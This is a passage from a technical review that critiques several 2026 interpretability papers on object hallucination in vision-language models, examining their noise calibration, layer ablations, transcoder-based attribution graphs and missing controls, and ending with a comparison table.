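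Their evidence that the components within a pathway are redundant has a similar weakness. They compare the effect of restoring all the components together with the sum of their separate effects, ignoring signs. If one component contributes +2, another contributes −1, and the effects add up, the joint effect is 1 but the unsigned sum is 3. The resulting ratio of 0.33 would count as strong redundancy, and the paper's average ratio is 0.32.

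The paper describes its main results as coming from 400 held-out questions, but no number of correct answers out of 400 rounds to Llama's 84.6%, which is exactly 423 out of 500. The figures for three models fit 500 questions, so they probably include the 100 that the researchers used to choose the scaling factor.

Answering POPE questions requires the image, since noise reduced accuracy to about 50%. But the question never changes, so the design can find only components that relay visual information.

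### A hallucination circuit in the first layer

Some VLMs turn an image into discrete tokens. Their tokenizer replaces the vector for each image patch with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook, a step known as vector quantisation. Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, propose that many of these models share a hallucination circuit in the attention of their first layer, layer 0. They tested 25 models against three criteria:

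- Corrupting the image has to change the activations by at least 40% of their original size somewhere in the first eight layers, and again somewhere from layer 12 onwards.
- The last prompt token has to give enough attention to the image in the early layers.
- Noise has to bring more than 80% of the image embeddings closer to another example's codebook entry than to their own.

Ten models passed. Five were published models, and the researchers made the other five by adding quantisation to LLaVA-1.6. None of the criteria involves patching or disabling a component, so a pass doesn't establish that layer 0 affects the answer. The causal evidence comes from a separate experiment that sets the attention output of layer 0 to zero.

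The researchers list several limits. The link between a codebook's bias and the model's preferred answer is only an association. Steering directions have to be worked out again for each model. The evidence from longer descriptions comes from only one model, VILA-U, because the main effect wasn't significant in the other model they tested.

### Calibrating the noise for each model

Image embeddings differ greatly in magnitude between models, so the same noise could destroy the image information in one and barely affect it in another. Hegde and colleagues therefore choose the noise level separately for each model, aiming for a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the clean and noisy embeddings. This method needs no answers or labels. The resulting noise standard deviations range from 0.0063 for Chameleon to 10 for GILL.

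In a space with many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. If the noise is $\rho$ times as long as the embedding, then

$$\text{cosine similarity}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}.$$

A similarity of 0.5 means $\rho\approx1.73$. By the same formula, the three standard deviations in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* correspond to a similarity of about 0.32, assuming the image token values average close to zero. That method also adapts to each model's scale, but it removes more of the image.

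The calibration didn't always reach its target. Similarity was 0.39 for VILA-U and 0.66 for UniTok, so the noise was 2.4 times as long as the embeddings for VILA-U and 1.1 times as long for UniTok. UniTok failed the first criterion because its early change was 0.347, below the threshold of 0.4. Noise at the intended level would have been about 50% stronger for UniTok, and a 15% larger change would have met that criterion.

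When the researchers varied the threshold, only 0.4 reproduced their division of the models. At 0.35 a model that had failed would pass, and at 0.45 one of the ten would no longer pass. The division was much less sensitive to the other two thresholds. Lumina-mGPT, which was not used to set the thresholds, also passed all three criteria, but it answers "yes" to only 0.07% of POPE questions, so removing layer 0 could hardly change its behaviour.

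### Separating the type of corruption from the dataset

Hegde and colleagues used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. In 300 pairs, they swapped the image for another from *NaturalBench* (2024), a benchmark whose items contain two images and two questions with alternating answers. These items have the exclusive-or form, so answering them requires both the image and the question. In the other 200 pairs, they added noise to images from POPE.

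Every image swap comes from NaturalBench and every noise pair from POPE, so a difference between the two groups could be due to either the corruption or the questions. Adding noise to NaturalBench images and swapping images on POPE would provide the missing combinations. The researchers don't report the two groups separately. The main test seems to rely on the noise, because its early changes for VILA-U and Chameleon (0.93 and 0.64) match those listed for Gaussian noise in the robustness checks.

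Those checks tried three other corruptions on the same two models:

| Corruption | Vectors the tokenizer could produce? | Early change in VILA-U | Early change in Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Setting half of the image tokens to zero | No | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Shuffling the image tokens | Yes | Near zero | Near zero |
| Blurring the image before encoding | Yes | No early peak | Early peak |

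The researchers conclude that the circuit responds to the image's content, not its order. The second column, which isn't part of their analysis, suggests another explanation. In VILA-U, an early peak appeared only when the model received vectors that its tokenizer would never produce. A model trained only on vectors from a finite codebook may respond strongly to any others, whether or not layer 0 normally carries harmful information. Chameleon's response to blur shows that this can't be the full explanation for every model. Image swaps use only ordinary codes, so reporting the early change for the 300 swaps alone would test this explanation directly.

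### What removing layer 0 does

Setting the attention output of layer 0 to zero lowered VILA-U's share of "yes" answers on POPE from 81.0% to 72.6% and raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 66.1%. On a balanced benchmark, this means that false "yes" answers fell from 69% to 56% of the questions whose answer is "no", and correct ones fell from 93% to 89% of the questions whose answer is "yes". That is a better trade-off than in the table above, though a model that answers "yes" so often can give fewer "yes" answers without losing many correct ones.

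The ablation removes attention between words as well as attention to the image, and it sharply reduced accuracy in some models that had failed the three criteria. Qwen2.5-VL lost 34.3 points and Emu3 lost 30.9, while LLaVA-1.6 lost only 0.7. Hegde and colleagues treat the differences between models as evidence of a specific mechanism, but the large losses also show how much generic damage the ablation can do.

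They guard against this partly by discarding a model's results if ablation stops it from distinguishing questions with different answers. This excluded Liquid, which stopped saying "yes" and produced empty descriptions. They also ablated other layers of VILA-U. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points at layer 0 and 11.6 at layer 1, fell at layers 2 and 4, and didn't change at layers 8 and 16. Removing a preference for "yes" could raise accuracy, whereas generic damage wouldn't. DoLA, a method that adjusts the output by contrasting predictions from different layers, reached 79.4%, more than any of the ablations.

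The results for image descriptions are harder to explain by answer bias. Across 500 COCO pictures, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 10.3% to 7.1% after ablation, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 5.4 points for the drop. DoLA lowered it only to 9.9%. However, the descriptions after ablation were also half as long. When the researchers shortened the original descriptions to match, the difference was 2.4 points, and they give no interval for it.

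The proposed circuit includes every head in layer 0, so it can't be compared with a random set of heads from the same layer. The researchers found that 13 of the 32 heads account for half of the attention to the image, and they describe the circuit as a channel through the whole layer. A more specific control would hide only the image tokens from layer 0, then only the text tokens, and compare the effects.

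### Two retrained versions of LLaVA

To test whether quantisation causes the circuit, Hegde and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.6's language model and vision encoder fixed and trained two new projectors on the same captions. One had a linear layer and a codebook, and the other was a two-layer MLP without one. The codebook version met all three criteria. Removing layer 0 lowered its share of "yes" answers from 85.5% to 14.1%, and lowered the MLP version's from 13.7% to 8.7%.

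This is a stronger design than comparing published models that differ in many ways, but the two projectors differ in linearity as well as in the codebook. A linear projector without a codebook would be a closer match.

A bigger problem is that neither version can do the task. The one with the codebook scored 53.0% on POPE and the other 50.1%, while the original LLaVA-1.6 scored 86.0%. The experiment therefore compares a model that nearly always says "yes" with one that nearly always says "no". Seven of the ten models that passed score between 48.6% and 53.0% on POPE, so changes in their "yes" answers are weak evidence about how a working VLM uses an image.

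### Circuits made of learned features

An MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the same input, but through a much wider layer of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an input $x$, it computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

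where TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations. An attribution graph then traces how the active features affect one another and the output on one prompt. The method fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt, so that influences add up. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the strength of the connection.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B. They studied a few examples, including photographs of Mars and a sea otter, a simple sum and a hand with six fingers. For each graph, experts examined the features, grouped those with similar functions and treated the simplified graph as the circuit.

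The intervention shown in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* uses the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated features they had found using a picture of Earth. Later features and the final output then changed to Earth. The researchers judged the changes by inspection and report no success rate. The paper refers readers to its appendix for detailed experiments, but the published supplement only describes circuits.

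They say that the manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult, that they tested only one model, and that their maps of the relevant image regions can be hard to read. In tasks such as arithmetic, they also found it hard to distinguish features that carry out a computation from those that represent its result.

Two real photographs with the same prompt make a good counterfactual, and the result is evidence that the features can steer the answer. But "Earth" is also a likely ending to "This is the planet" without any picture. Suppressing the Mars features might produce it without any other change, so the researchers need to test suppression alone and try the reverse change, from Earth to Mars. They could also compare the result with the effect of random features from the same layers, matched in number and strength.

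A different control would activate the Earth features on a mismatched image, such as a banana. If the model answers "Earth", the features may simply promote that word. The question could also be changed to ask for the planet's colour. A model that uses the new visual information should answer "blue", while one that is only pushed towards the word might answer "Earth".

### Reconstruction error and single-prompt graphs

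Transcoders copy MLPs imperfectly, so researchers add the difference between the real and predicted output at each layer as an error term. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses graphs built this way for language models, points out that the resulting model matches the original only on the input that produced the error terms.

Error terms complicate interventions. If researchers keep the error terms from the Mars picture while activating Earth features, those terms may still carry information about Mars. If researchers leave them out, they are testing a different model. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with transcoders. Adding the same feature directions to the original Gemma would test whether the result depends on the transcoders. The error can also matter most for unusual images, because a detail such as a sixth finger may account for very little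 of the variance but decide the answer.

In the six-finger example, the model completed the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is" with five, and the graph linked the image to a feature for hands and the number five. The researchers found no feature for six objects. The model may not have counted the fingers, or the transcoder may have missed the feature. The prompt alone could also favour five. Running the prompt with a gray image, a normal hand and a picture without hands would help separate these explanations.

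A single attribution graph describes only one run, so it can't show whether a feature combines the image and the question. Measuring that interaction contrast takes four runs. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show how they are formed, which is a likely place for the combination to happen. In the ball-and-cube task, the question may determine which object the model attends to. The graph could then trace "red" from the ball to the answer without showing why the model attended to the ball and not the cube.

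### Circuits selected by people

People who label features usually know the picture and the answer, which makes it easy to find a plausible story. Yang and colleagues increased this risk by using small sets of images related to the example. They report that 30 sea otter pictures made the features in the sea otter graph much easier to interpret. But if annotators see mostly sea otters, a feature for wet fur or open water can look like a sea otter feature. Adding pictures of seals, beavers and empty sea would make the label more reliable. A second annotator who doesn't know the model's answer could also repeat the grouping.

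Labels may also fail to carry over between prompts. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders for Gemma-3-4B and counted how many different words activate each feature. Of 40,960 features per layer, only four responded to a single word, while about half responded to between 21 and 100. Responding to several words isn't necessarily a fault, since a feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and "puppy", but a label based on one prompt still needs testing on others.

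### Removing image patches instead of features

Damianos and colleagues used transcoders, which learn features that predict an MLP's output from its input, to find the image patches that matter most for a word in a description. They removed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches and measured the change in the word's probability. They did the same with sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct an activation. Both methods left about 5% of the variance unexplained. In the examples shown, the patches chosen with transcoders were more relevant and removing them had a larger effect, but the paper gives no averages.

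As a control, the researchers paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated pictures. Removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect on the answer. This control resembles the text-solvable arm discussed earlier, and it is good evidence that removing patches doesn't damage the model generally. It is weaker evidence about the transcoders, because removing any other patches would probably have had no effect either. A more informative baseline would be removing random patches in the description task, including patches from other objects of the same size.

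The main gap is that these interventions change the image rather than the traced features. They can show that the word "dog" depends on the patches showing a dog, but that would be true whichever features carried the information. To test the circuit, the researchers would need to disable its features while keeping the image intact, then compare the effect with that of disabling random features of similar activation.

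They also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal hallucinations. A classifier using five properties of the graphs for 150 answers distinguished hallucinated from correct answers with an AUC of 0.68. The paper's random baseline has an AUC of 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests that such a small test is noisy. The most influential property was the average distance between connected tokens, which may depend on the length of the question or answer. Training a classifier on only those lengths would test this. The researchers call the result preliminary and list the small samples and single model among the study's limitations.

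### The four papers compared

The table gives the status of each control, with the main remaining explanation in the last row.

| Control | *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | Hegde and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the task needs both inputs | Partly: noise reduces accuracy to chance | Partly: balanced questions in one dataset, no blind run | Not reported | Not reported |
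| Second real image | Not reported | Partly: not separated from noise | Partly: one example | Not reported |
| Interaction contrast | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Intervention on the proposed circuit | Done | Done | Partly: one example, no success rate | Not reported |
| Check for answer bias | Partly: only for another method | Partly: "yes" rates and logits | Not reported | Not reported |
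| Random components | Partly: five sets in three models | Partly: other layers, no random heads | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mismatched or text-solvable arm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: examples, no averages |
| Text version of the same task | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Untrained or retrained model | Not reported | Partly: both retrained versions score near chance | Not reported | Not reported |
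| Main rival explanation | A preference for "no" | Answer bias, or a reaction to unnatural vectors | The prompt already favours "Earth" | Other features carry the image information |
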